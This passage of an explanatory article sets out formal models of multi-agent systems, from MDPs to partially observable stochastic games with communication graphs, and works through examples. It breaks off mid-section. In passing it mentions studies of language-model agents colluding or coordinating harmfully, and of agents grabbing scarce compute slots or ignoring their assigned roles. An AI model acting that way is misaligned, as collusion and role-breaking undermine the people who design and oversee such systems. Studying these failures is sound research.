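# Formal models of multi-agent systems: agents, joint actions, observations and communication graphs

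## What are the building blocks, and where does the model come from?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a trader, a computer on a network, or a program built on a language model. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists have studied such groups since the 1950s, and their models are closely related. The most general of these models is a tuple (an ordered list of mathematical objects) that specifies the agents, the possible states of the environment, the actions available to each agent, how actions change the environment, what each agent observes, who can send messages to whom, and what each agent gains. It is usually called a partially observable stochastic game (POSG) with a communication graph.

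Researchers describe a group as a tuple so that they can make exact claims about it. The claim "these agents will learn to cooperate" is hard to confirm or refute because it doesn't specify what the agents know, what they want or how long they have. Once the tuple specifies those things, a researcher can compute the best result the group could reach, prove that every group of a certain kind has some property, or simulate the group many times with one entry changed.

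### The basic terms

A small example from *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates most of the vocabulary. Two nodes of a network share one broadcast channel, and each node can store a single message. At every step, each node either sends or waits. If only one sends, its message gets through; if both send, the messages collide and remain stored. After a successful send, a new message arrives on the next step with probability 0.9 at the first node and 0.1 at the second.

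The *state* is everything about the environment that matters for what happens next, here mainly which of the two stores are full. An *action* is what one agent does at one step, and the *joint action* is the list of all the agents' actions at that step, for instance "send, wait". Together, the state and the joint action determine a *probability distribution* over the next state, which gives each possible next state a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. If both stores are full and only the first node sends, the next state is "both full" with probability 0.9 and "only the second full" with probability 0.1.

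That distribution depends only on the present state and the joint action, which is called the *Markov property*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* writes the transition rule as F(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, s), where xₖ is the new state, xₖ₋₁ is the previous state and s is the choices the players made there. Whether the property holds depends largely on what the modeller includes in the state. If the channel needed a rest after three sends in a row, the modeller would add a counter to the state and the property would hold again, though the set of states would be larger. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, built a game in which agents in a social network guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. The state contains the current network, the true answer, the time and each agent's last guess.

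An *observation* is what one agent learns at one step. On the channel, each node gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through, and neither observes whether the other has a message waiting. A *reward* is the number an agent receives at one step. Here both nodes receive 1 when a message gets through and 0 otherwise. The *horizon* is the number of steps the system runs. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) points out that with a finite horizon an agent's total reward cannot diverge, because it is a finite sum. For runs without end, modellers usually multiply each reward by a constant below 1, the discount factor, once for every step that precedes it, so that the total stays finite.

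These pieces are enough to calculate exactly how well the agents can do. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. For four steps with both stores full at the start, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues computed the best possible pair of policies. It earns 3.89 on average, compared with 4 if a message got through at every step.

The only part missing from the channel example is a *directed graph*, which is a set of points, one for each agent, with arrows between some of them. If an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can send the second a message, the second can send one back only if there is also an arrow in the other direction. A manager who writes to fifty employees and reads no replies has fifty arrows going out and none coming in. If the arrows can change from one step to the next, the graph is called time-varying.

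### From one agent to several

It is easiest to reach the POSG by starting from one agent with a perfect view and adding one difficulty at a time.

The starting point is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000; put online again in 2013) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward R(s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards over the horizon. Since it observes the state exactly, and the state contains everything that matters for the future, the agent doesn't need to remember its past. Its policy only has to map the current state and the time to an action.

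In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state directly. A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of observations and a table O(o | a, s′), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. One observation may fit several states, so past observations are useful evidence, and the policy has to map the whole history of observations to an action. Instead of using the whole history, the agent can keep a probability distribution over the states, called its belief, and update it after every action and observation. Because the agent always knows its own belief, this turns the problem into an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, which is awkward but manageable.

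The other extension keeps the state fully observable and adds agents. In a *stochastic game*, all agents observe the state and act at once. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. If only one agent has any influence, the game is an MDP again. With two or more active agents, "the best policy" is no longer well defined, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. Game theorists instead look for an equilibrium, most often a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy (one policy for each agent) from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

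A POSG has both difficulties. After each joint action, the environment produces a new state and a separate observation for each agent. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues combine these in one probability, P(s′, **o** | s, **a**), where **a** is the joint action and **o** is the list of all the agents' observations. The trick with beliefs does not carry over directly, because two nodes that have observed different things hold different beliefs about the state and so have no common belief on which to base a plan. Each node also has to guess what the other will do next, which depends on what the other has observed. They therefore widen the notion of belief to a joint distribution over the state and the other agents' remaining plans.

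If all agents in a POSG share one reward, the model is a *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP. The broadcast channel is an example. The agents have no conflict of interest because they share a reward, but they still differ in what they know.

| Model | Agents | What each agent observes | Rewards | Simpler model it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | the state | one | – |
| POMDP | one | a partial or noisy signal | one | MDP, if the signal always reveals the state |
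| Stochastic game | several | the state | one per agent | MDP, if only one agent has any influence |
| POSG | several | its own signal | one per agent | stochastic game, if every signal reveals the state; POMDP, if there is one agent |
| Dec-POMDP | several | its own signal | one, shared by all | POMDP, if there is one agent |

### Where the model came from

Historically, the stochastic game came well before most of the other models in the table. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. It had two players with exactly opposed interests, and play was certain to end eventually. Shapley proved that such a game has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's rule depends only on the current state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic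 games* recounts that A. M. Fink later extended the existence result to many players whose interests need not be opposed. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, settled a long-standing question about two-player games that never end, and their players, like Shapley's, still observed the current state at every stage.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a general definition of games that covered players who do not see everything. In 1953, the year of Shapley's paper, Harold Kuhn generalised their definition into what became the standard formulation, the extensive-form game, which describes a game as a tree of moves. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) explains that Kuhn handled missing information by sorting each player's moves into "information sets" and requiring a strategy to make the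 same choice at every move in a set, since the player cannot tell those moves apart. A POSG with a finite horizon is an extensive-form game written with a state and transition probabilities, which is far more compact than drawing every branch.

Economists met the same difficulty when studying organisations, whose members share a goal but not their information. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, credit Jacob Marschak with first formulating the problem in the mid-1950s. Radner (1959), in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, defined a team decision problem as one with two or more decisions that can depend on different information and jointly produce one payoff. This is a Dec-POMDP with a single round of decisions. Radner then showed that linear decision rules are optimal for static teams, in which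 no member's action affects what another member observes, when uncertainty is Gaussian (bell-curve) and costs are quadratic.

When actions do affect what others observe, that result can fail, as a very small example shows. Control engineers normally assumed that all actions at a given time use the same data and that controllers never lose data. Witsenhausen (1968) dropped this assumption in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*. In his problem, a first controller observes a random number exactly and may shift it. A second controller observes the shifted number with added noise and estimates it. The team's penalty is k² times the square of the shift, plus the square of the estimation error. The equations are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalty is quadratic, so a linear rule would be optimal for a single controller with perfect memory.

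With two controllers, linear rules can perform badly. Suppose the random number has typical size σ = 1/k and the penalty for shifting it shrinks toward zero. The best linear pair of rules then has a cost close to 1, while Witsenhausen found a nonlinear pair whose cost falls to about 0.40. The first controller moves the number to +σ or −σ, whichever matches its sign, so the second only has to tell two widely separated values apart. In effect, the first controller's action also serves as a message. Witsenhausen also held that the model should treat real communication links, with their delays, noise and costs, as part of the system under control.

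Ho and Chu drew these dependencies as a directed graph. An arrow runs from one team member to another if the first member's action affects what the second observes, and a dotted line means the second also knows everything the first knew. If every arrow has a dotted line with it, the second member can work out what the first did, and the problem reduces to the static kind Radner had solved. Witsenhausen's example has an arrow with no dotted line.

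Computer scientists took up the subject with robots in mind. In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman described two robots pushing a box, where communicating takes time away from pushing. Someone can plan for both robots in advance, but between messages each must act on its own sensor readings. They named the model the Dec-POMDP. They acknowledged that control theory already had models of this sort and that another group had used essentially the same one under a different name. Their own contribution was to show how hard such problems are to solve. The 2004 paper on POSGs gave each agent its own reward and presented the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for that wider class.

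Neither of these models has a separate entry for communication. Sending a message is one of an agent's actions, and receiving one is part of its observation. More recent work includes a communication graph explicitly. In *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025), the graph changes at random between rounds of communication but keeps the same number of links. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adds a time-varying graph to an ordinary POSG. Agents in both papers use the links only during training. Seier and colleagues trained populations of up to 1,000 agents that use the graph while acting, with each agent observing its neighbours' previous guesses.

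By 2026 researchers were describing groups of language-model agents in the same form. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a group as a tuple with seven entries, one of which specifies who may send messages to whom at each moment. The arrows in its communication graph run from sender to receiver. In the opinion game of Seier and colleagues, an arrow runs from each agent to any agent it pays attention to, so information flows against the arrows. A reader comparing the two papers has to reverse one of the diagrams. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion among language-model agents, also starts from the classical cooperative theory, with its joint reward, partial observability and limited communication. It adds that agents who use natural language have more ways to coordinate, and more ways to do so harmfully.

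Huang and colleagues use the model mainly to control experiments. They specify a deterministic environment and decide beforehand how to measure failure from outside the agents. Then they change one feature of the interaction, such as the communication graph or an incentive, and keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed. In one set-up, several agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to move up the queue. The researchers vary the fee and count how often a few agents capture the cheap slots. Because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, they repeat each condition several times before attributing a change in that count to the fee.

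## What does each part of the tuple say, and how does one step run?

Huang and colleagues write a multi-agent system as M = ⟨N, S, A, T, O, C, U⟩. Most of these entries also appear, under other letters, in the partially observable stochastic game (POSG) that Bernstein and colleagues defined in 2004. The main addition is C, the communication topology. The networked POSG in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* also has a graph.

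| Part of the model | Bernstein and colleagues | *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | I | D | N |
| States | S | S | S |
| Starting probabilities | b⁰ | δ₀ | outside the tuple |
| Joint actions | A | A | A |
| Change of state | P(s′, **o** \| s, **a**) | P | T |
| Possible observations | O₁, O₂, … | O | O |
| Probabilities of observations | inside P | p_O | outside the tuple |
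| Links | none | Gₜ, undirected | C(i, j, t), directed |
| Rewards | R₁, R₂, … | R¹, R², … | u₁, u₂, … |

### The seven entries

N = {1, 2, …, N} is the set of agents, and the same letter stands for how many there are. S is the set of states. Each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ, and A contains every combination of one action per agent, so three agents with two actions each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions. T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that the state becomes s′ after the agents take joint action **a** in state s. O contains every possible list of one observation per agent. U is a list of utility functions, where uᵢ(s, **a**) is the reward agent i receives when the agents take joint action **a** in state s.

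C(i, j, t) equals 1 if agent i may send agent j a message at step t, and 0 otherwise. At each step, the pairs with a 1 are the arrows of a directed graph. In a pipeline of three agents, each handing its work to the next, C(1, 2, t) and C(2, 3, t) equal 1 and all other entries equal 0. If the last agent may report back to the first from step 5 onwards, C(3, 1, t) changes from 0 to 1 at t = 5. The graph in the networked POSG is undirected, so it cannot by itself represent a one-way pipeline. The networked POSG paper adds a matrix of weights, also called C, in which a positive entry (i, j) means that i receives from j, whereas in Huang and colleagues' C it means that i sends to j.

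C depends only on the time and the two agents' names. It therefore suits a system whose designer fixes the channels in advance, but other recent models let the agents shape the graph. The tuple in *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a graph for each step, which the agents' actions determine. Each language-model agent chooses among six ways of communicating, such as working alone, broadcasting to everyone or debating with one partner, and their joint choice produces that round's graph. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) has no entry for a graph. Its transition function governs how information spreads after each joint action, so the pattern of interaction depends on the agents' decisions. A modeller could still describe either system with Huang and colleagues' C by setting every entry to 1 and allowing agents to stay silent. C would then contain only permissions,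 and the modeller would have to look at the messages to see who contacted whom.

### Three observers

A small example shows what a complete specification involves. A hidden state is either L or R. Three agents each get an imperfect look at it, each picks L or R, and the team earns 1 only if all three picks are right. As a tuple, with the parts that Huang and colleagues keep outside it added, the example looks like this:

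- N = {1, 2, 3}.
- S = {L, R}, and the run starts in each state with probability 1/2.
- Aᵢ = {L, R} for each agent, so A has eight joint actions, from (L, L, L) to (R, R, R).
- T(s, **a**, s) = 1 for every joint action, because picking does not change the state.
- Oᵢ = {L, R} for each agent. Whatever the state is, each agent observes it correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others.
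- C(i, j, t) = 0 for every pair of agents, so there are no links.
- uᵢ(s, **a**) = 1 if all three actions match s, and 0 otherwise. All three agents have this same utility.
- The horizon is one step.

Since the agents share one reward, this is a Dec-POMDP. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon always has a deterministic optimal joint policy. Each agent here has four deterministic rules: pick what it observed, pick the opposite, always pick L, or always pick R. The three agents therefore have 4³ = 64 deterministic joint policies, which makes the best value easy to find by hand.

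Picking the opposite of what it observed never helps an agent, since it is then right with probability 0.2 in either state, compared with 0.8 if it trusts its observation. If all three agents pick what they observed, they are all right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If all three always pick L, they are all right whenever the state is L, which gives a value of 0.5. Combining the two rules does worse: the value is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 if one agent always picks L and two trust their observations, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if two always pick L and one trusts its observation. If one agent always picks L and another always picks R, the value is 0.

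The best value without links is therefore 0.512, only slightly better than the blind policy. If each agent's accuracy fell below about 0.794 (the cube root of one half), the team would do better to ignore its observations and agree beforehand on L.

### One step, in order

Huang and colleagues' definitions put the events of step t in this order:

1. The environment is in state s(t), and each agent i receives an observation oᵢ(t), whose probabilities depend on that state.
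2. Each agent writes messages to the agents it has arrows to, and receives the messages addressed to it, mᵢ(t).
3. Each agent draws an action aᵢ(t) from its policy.
4. The state changes to s(t+1), with probabilities that depend on s(t) and the joint action **a**(t).
5. Each agent receives the reward uᵢ(s(t), **a**(t)), which depends on the state before the change.

In one run of the example, the state is L, the three agents observe L, L and R, and no agent sends a message. The agents then choose L, L and R, and each receives a reward of 0.

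Bernstein and colleagues begin each step with the action, so agents choose their first action before observing anything. Oliehoek and colleagues put the observation before the action, as Huang and colleagues do, but they define the first observation as empty, so the first action is still uninformed by any observation. To fit the three observers into Bernstein's or Oliehoek's model, a modeller has to add an opening step in which the agents' actions have no effect and the agents receive their observations. Rewards in these models depend on the state and the joint action but not on the time, so the state must also include whether the opening step is over. The example then has four states and two steps, and its value is still 0.512.

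The definitions also differ in what observations can depend on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines a Dec-POMDP in which observation probabilities depend on the current state and the last joint action. In the 2026 definition by Huang and colleagues, they depend only on the state. On the broadcast channel, for example, a node's signal depends on what both nodes just did, so under the 2026 definition the modeller must store the outcome of the last attempt in the state.

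The timing of messages has more effect on what a group can do. Huang and colleagues define agent i's local history at step t as

hᵢ(t) = (oᵢ(0), mᵢ(0), aᵢ(0), …, oᵢ(t)),

and the policy chooses the action from this history. The list ends with the current observation, before the current messages. Taken literally, a message that arrives at step t cannot affect an action until step t+1, although the listed order (observation, message, action) suggests that agents read their messages before acting. If the three observers had links and still only one step, the links would be useless.

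One way round this is to use the five phases into which Huang and colleagues divide a run: initialisation, deliberation, coordination, execution and adaptation. During deliberation, agents observe and exchange messages without taking executable actions, so whatever they learn is already in their histories when execution starts. One deliberation step before the pick would be enough for the three observers. Because the history includes an action at every step, the modeller should also give each agent a "do nothing" action.

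Other models specify the timing explicitly. In the grid game in *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of language-model agents, agents first act on the environment and then send messages, which arrive at the start of the next round. Jiang and colleagues run their agents one after another along the arrows of the graph, so an agent can use what its predecessors wrote in the same round. This ordering exists only if no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so two agents that write to each other need a further rule to determine which goes first.

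Rewards do not appear in the local history either, so an agent can't react to its reward during a run unless the modeller includes it in the observation. Oliehoek and colleagues defend this convention by arguing that a reward could reveal something about the state, and that everything an agent learns should be in its observations. The convention has an odd consequence in their test problem, where two agents stand in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. If an agent opens the wrong door, the tiger attacks and the team receives a penalty, but neither agent observes this and the run continues.

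### What the 2026 tuple leaves open

The seven entries are not enough to calculate the reward a group will receive. They include no starting probabilities or horizon, and they list the possible observations but not how likely each one is. Huang and colleagues add those likelihoods afterwards, in a separate observation model for each agent that gives the probabilities of its observations in each state.

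Separate observation models do not specify how the agents' errors are related. Suppose the three observers look through the same dirty window and are always right or wrong together. Each is still right with probability 0.8, and so is the whole team. If instead no two of them ever err together, the chance that at least one errs is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and trusting the observations earns only 0.4. The team should then always pick L, for 0.5. So the same tuple, with the same observation model for each agent, is compatible with best values from 0.5 to 0.8. The single joint probability in Bernstein and colleagues' POSG avoids this problem. With separate models, the modeller has to state independence as an assumption. Oliehoek and colleagues do so for the tiger problem, where each listening agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and both do with probability 0.85² ≈ 0.72.

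The other large gap is message content. The tuple specifies who may write to whom, but not what they may write. C represents a link that carries one bit the same way as a link that carries a ten-page report. Huang and colleagues define the message rule separately, as a function μᵢ that takes agent i's history and observation and returns a message from a set Mᵢ. Their notation is loose. The function returns one message, although an agent may write something different to each recipient. The symbol mᵢ(t) also stands for messages received in the definition of the history, but for a message sent in a later section on misreporting. A reader who wants to simulate the model has to settle these points first.

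As *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* notes, a modeller can instead include messages in the actions and observations, as the older models do. The model then needs no separate message rule, but the number of actions grows quickly. If each of the three observers could send one bit to each of the other two, its action would be a pick and two bits, giving 8 actions per agent instead of 2, and 512 joint actions instead of 8. With messages in ordinary language the numbers become enormous, which is a good practical reason to keep messages separate. Chu and colleagues also separate them, giving each agent one function for decisions and another for communication.

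A utility uᵢ(s, **a**) depends only on the state and the joint action, so it can't directly penalise messages if they belong to neither. In real systems of language models, however, messages use computing resources. Jiang and colleagues reward a team for accuracy and subtract a penalty that grows with the number of tokens it uses (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), up to a budget of 10,000. To express such a penalty in the 2026 tuple, the modeller would have to add the messages to the actions or keep a token count in the state.

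Huang and colleagues also give a formula for how an agent updates its belief about the state. The agent starts with its old belief, works out what the joint action has probably done to the state, and gives more weight to states in which its new observation was likely. The agent must know the joint action to do this, but it generally knows only its own action. The formula also has no term for messages. If agent 1 observes L, its belief in L is 0.8. A truthful message that agent 2 also observed L should raise that to about 0.94, but under the formula it stays at 0.8. Huang and colleagues say that language-model agents only approximate this updating, by reasoning over the text in their context, so the formula is best read as an ideal for an agent that sees everyone's actions.

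The adaptation phase, in which agents revise their policies between runs, has a similar problem. The update rule takes the true states and the joint actions as input. This suits a trainer with a full record of the run but not an agent that learns by rereading its own transcript, even though Huang and colleagues list learning from context among the mechanisms.

The points the definition leaves open matter when someone wants to derive a result from the definition alone, or to compare two systems that share a tuple. They don't prevent anyone from running a simulation, since the programmer has to settle each one in the code.

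### Utilities, roles and information

Besides the individual utilities, Huang and colleagues define a system objective U_sys(s, **a**), which the designer uses to score each step for the group as a whole. It is not part of the tuple, and agents need not pursue it. Each agent's utility uᵢ describes what that agent is trying to achieve. If every uᵢ equals U_sys, the agents form a team. Otherwise, the individual utilities can conflict with the system objective.

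Suppose the three observers' accuracy drops to 0.75 and each agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its own pick is right, while the designer still wants all three to be right at once. Each agent now does best by trusting its observation, which gives it an expected reward of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it would get by always picking L. But then all three are right with probability only 0.75³ ≈ 0.42, which is worse for the designer than the 0.5 they would achieve if they all always picked L.

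Whether there is a conflict depends on which system objective the designer chooses. Huang and colleagues use the sum of the agents' scores in one of their tests. *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025) uses the average, which ranks joint policies in the same way when the number of agents is fixed. The example has no conflict under either objective, because the expected sum is 2.25 when every agent trusts its observation and 1.5 when every agent picks L. Zhaikhan and colleagues also call their model a Dec-POMDP, although each agent has its own reward function. Bernstein and colleagues use that name more strictly and require a shared reward. In Zhaikhan and colleagues' model, the shared quantity is the average that the agents jointly maximize.

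Roles and information partitions are optional additions. A role assignment ρ gives each agent a role, such as planner or verifier, and each role has a set of permissible tasks. Huang and colleagues do not say how tasks relate to the actions in Aᵢ, so a role by itself does not rule out any action. In their warehouse test, the instructions tell one agent to pick items off the shelves and the other to pack them, but the software is designed to let either agent ignore its role and do both jobs. To make a role binding, a modeller would remove the forbidden actions from Aᵢ or define T so that they have no effect.

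An information partition sorts the states into groups that an agent cannot tell apart. It works well when observations are exact. For example, a guard who sees only the ground floor of a building cannot tell apart states that differ only on other floors. Partitions are harder to use with noisy observations. With just the two states L and R, a partition can represent an observer who knows the state or one who knows nothing, but not one who is right with probability 0.8. To represent that observer, the modeller has to include the observations in the state. Each state then combines the truth with three signals, giving 2 × 2³ = 16 states, and each agent's partition splits them into two groups of eight according to that agent's signal. A partition also describes only one moment. Agents can tell more states apart as they observe more, so a later definition by Huang and colleagues lets each agent's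 information vary with time.

### From the tuple to trajectories

Once a modeller has filled these gaps and chosen a joint policy, every possible trajectory has a definite probability. Treutlein and colleagues define their Dec-POMDP so that a joint policy yields a probability distribution over entire histories, which contain all the states, observations, actions and rewards of a run. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the events in the order in which they happen. For the three observers, a trajectory consists of a state s, three observations and three actions, and its probability is

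1/2 × O₁(o₁ | s) O₂(o₂ | s) O₃(o₃ | s) × π₁(a₁ | o₁) π₂(a₂ | o₂) π₃(a₃ | o₃).

Oᵢ(oᵢ | s) is the probability that agent i observes oᵢ in state s, and πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the agent then chooses aᵢ under its policy. The first two parts come from the model and the last from the joint policy. Multiplying the agents' policies together assumes that each agent makes its random choices independently of the others, given its own history.

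There are 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 conceivable trajectories. If every agent picks what it observed, 112 of them have probability zero, because in each of those some agent's action differs from its observation. The other 16 fall into four kinds:

| Agents that are wrong | Trajectories | Probability of each | Total probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.256 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.064 | 0.384 | 0 |
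| 2 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0 |

The value of the joint policy is the sum of each reward times its probability, which is again 0.512. The same table also gives probabilities that don't involve the reward. For example, at least two of the three agents are right with probability 0.896, and all three pick the same thing with probability 0.52.

Each step of a longer run adds one factor for the observations, one for each agent's action given its local history, and one for the change of state. If agents exchange messages, the calculation needs the message rules μᵢ as well as the joint policy. A rule that always produces the same message after the same history contributes a factor of 1 or 0. A language model may produce different messages after the same history, so its rule has to give a probability for each possible message.

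Listing every trajectory soon becomes impractical. If the three observers looked and picked ten times while the state stayed the same, there would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ (2 × 64¹⁰) conceivable trajectories. Oliehoek and colleagues instead calculate the value of a joint policy step by step. For each combination of a state and the agents' histories, they add the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the combinations that can follow. Several earlier states can lead to the same combination, so they compute its value once and reuse it. This saves a lot of computation, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon.

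## How does a policy turn a local history into an action?

Each of the three observers acted once, after a single observation. In a longer run, an agent's local history keeps growing, and its policy has to cover every possible history. Huang and colleagues define a policy as a function πᵢ : Hᵢ → Δ(Aᵢ), where Hᵢ is the set of agent i's possible local histories and Δ(Aᵢ) is the set of probability distributions over its actions. For each history, the policy returns a distribution, such as "send with probability 0.7, wait with probability 0.3", and the agent draws its action from that distribution.

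If two trajectories give an agent the same local history, its policy must return the same distribution over actions in both, even if the hidden states differ. This constraint ensures that agents choose actions using only the information available to them.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

In the tiger problem of Oliehoek and colleagues, the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door, and each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening is accurate with probability 0.85. If an agent listens twice, it hears the tiger on the left both times with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it is on the right. After hearing left twice, and as long as nobody has opened a door, the agent can infer that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7225/0.745 ≈ 0.97. If it had heard right and then left, the probability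 would be 0.5. The latest observation is "left" in both histories, but only the first history gives the agent a good reason to open the right door.

An agent's history also includes its own actions. In the tiger problem, the tiger's position is reset at random whenever any agent opens a door, so what an agent heard before then no longer indicates where the tiger is.

A deterministic policy for a few steps can be drawn as a *policy tree*. Each node is an action and each branch is an observation. This one covers three steps of the tiger problem:

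```
listen
├── hears left:  listen
│   ├── hears left:  open the right door
│   └── hears right: listen
└── hears right: listen
    ├── hears left:  listen
    └── hears right: open the left door
```

The tree has seven nodes, one for each sequence of zero, one or two sounds. With three actions and two observations, there are 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 local histories over the three steps, because a history also records the agent's actions. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a deterministic policy can leave the actions out, since an agent that follows a fixed tree can work out what it did from what it heard. An agent that randomises can't infer its actions this way, so its policy has to cover all 43 histories. Even the number of deterministic trees grows extremely fast with the horizon, which makes them hard to search.

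### Randomising at every decision, or once at the start

An agent can randomise in two ways. With a *behavioural* policy, it makes a fresh random choice at each decision, with probabilities that depend on its local history. Huang and colleagues' πᵢ is behavioural. With a *mixed* policy, the agent randomly picks one complete deterministic plan, such as a policy tree, before the run begins and follows it to the end.

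Kuhn's theorem states that mixed and behavioural policies are equivalent if the agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it has observed or done. In the version given in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every mixed policy has a behavioural policy that contributes the same probability to every possible ending of the game, and vice versa. An observer therefore couldn't tell which kind of policy the agent used by watching its actions, over any number of runs.

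To turn a mixed policy into a behavioural one, take a local history h and keep only the plans under which the agent could have reached h. The probability of action a at h is then

π(a | h) = (total probability of the remaining plans that choose a at h) / (total probability of the remaining plans).

Suppose an agent picks L or R twice, and its mixed policy chooses between the plans "L both times" and "R both times" with probability 1/2 each. At the first pick both plans are possible, so the agent picks L with probability 1/2. If it picks L, only "L both times" is still possible, so it picks L again with probability 1. The equivalent behavioural policy tosses a coin for the first pick and then repeats that pick.

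This works only if the agent remembers its first pick. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) discusses an agent that has forgotten its first move by the time it makes its second. Suppose such an agent picks L with probability p the first time and q the second time. Its picks always match only if p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q are both 0, so a behavioural policy can guarantee a match only by always picking L (p = q = 1) or always picking R (p = q = 0). The mixed policy still produces two Ls or two Rs with equal probability if the agent remembers the plan it drew, even though it has forgotten the pick.

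A more severe kind of forgetting gives the advantage to policies that randomise afresh at each decision. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who leaves a bar and must take the second exit to get home. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second, and 1 for driving past both to a motel. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether one has already gone by. A deterministic plan must therefore prescribe the same action at both exits, and the best such plan is to drive on, for a payoff of 1. Drawing a plan at random can't improve on this. A driver who randomises afresh at each exit, continuing with probability p, has an expected payoff of 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

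The driver also has trouble sticking to that policy. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at an exit it seems reasonable to assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. Given that belief, Piccione and Rubinstein's formula yields a best p of 1/3 instead of 2/3, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected since leaving the bar. Under perfect recall this conflict doesn't arise, and an agent can work out its policy in advance or along the way and do equally well.

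A policy that takes the full local history as input automatically has perfect recall. The history contains all the agent's own actions and grows at every step, so the agent can also count how many steps have passed. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) prove that games unrolled from a slightly extended POSG always have perfect recall. They add that no real game against people can force a player to forget, and suggest modelling forgetfulness as a property of a particular agent. Bernstein and colleagues' algorithm discards a policy tree when a random mixture of other trees can replace it, and their proof uses Kuhn's theorem to treat the replacement as a mixture of complete plans.

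### What an agent must believe about the others

An agent alone in the tiger's hallway can act on its belief instead of its history. It doesn't need to remember the order of the sounds once it has worked out that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97.

In a group, even a perfectly accurate belief about the state may not be enough for an agent to choose its action, because the best action can also depend on what the other agents do. Suppose the first node on the broadcast channel knows for certain that both stores are full. It should wait if the other node is about to send, and send if the other node is about to wait.

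This is why the beliefs in Bernstein and colleagues' algorithm also cover the other agents' remaining plans, each written as a policy tree. The tiger problem shows what such a belief looks like. Suppose both agents follow the tree above, and the first has heard the tiger on the left twice. The second agent's remaining plan is a single action, which depends on what it has heard:

| The second agent heard | It will now | Probability, according to the first agent |
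|---|---|---|
| left twice | open the right door | 0.70 |
| one of each | listen | 0.26 |
| right twice | open the left door | 0.04 |

These probabilities affect the first agent's choice because the reward depends on both actions. Opening the correct door together earns a larger reward than opening it alone, and the penalty for the wrong door is smaller if both agents open it. The first agent can calculate the table only because it knows which tree the second is following. Otherwise, it would also have to consider what the second agent believes about the first agent's plan, and so on, which requires a larger model.

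This wider belief is also harder to use. With one agent, a planner can discard the policy trees and keep only their values, because the agent can recover its best action at each step by looking one step ahead. Bernstein and colleagues had no way to do this with several agents, so their algorithm must also store the trees. Oliehoek's *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* reported in 2013 that nobody knew whether an agent's observation history could be summarised more compactly without first fixing the other agents' policies. A planner that hasn't yet chosen those policies must therefore assume that each agent acts on its whole history.

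### Checking the belief update

The belief update of Huang and colleagues depends on the joint action, of which an agent generally knows only its own part:

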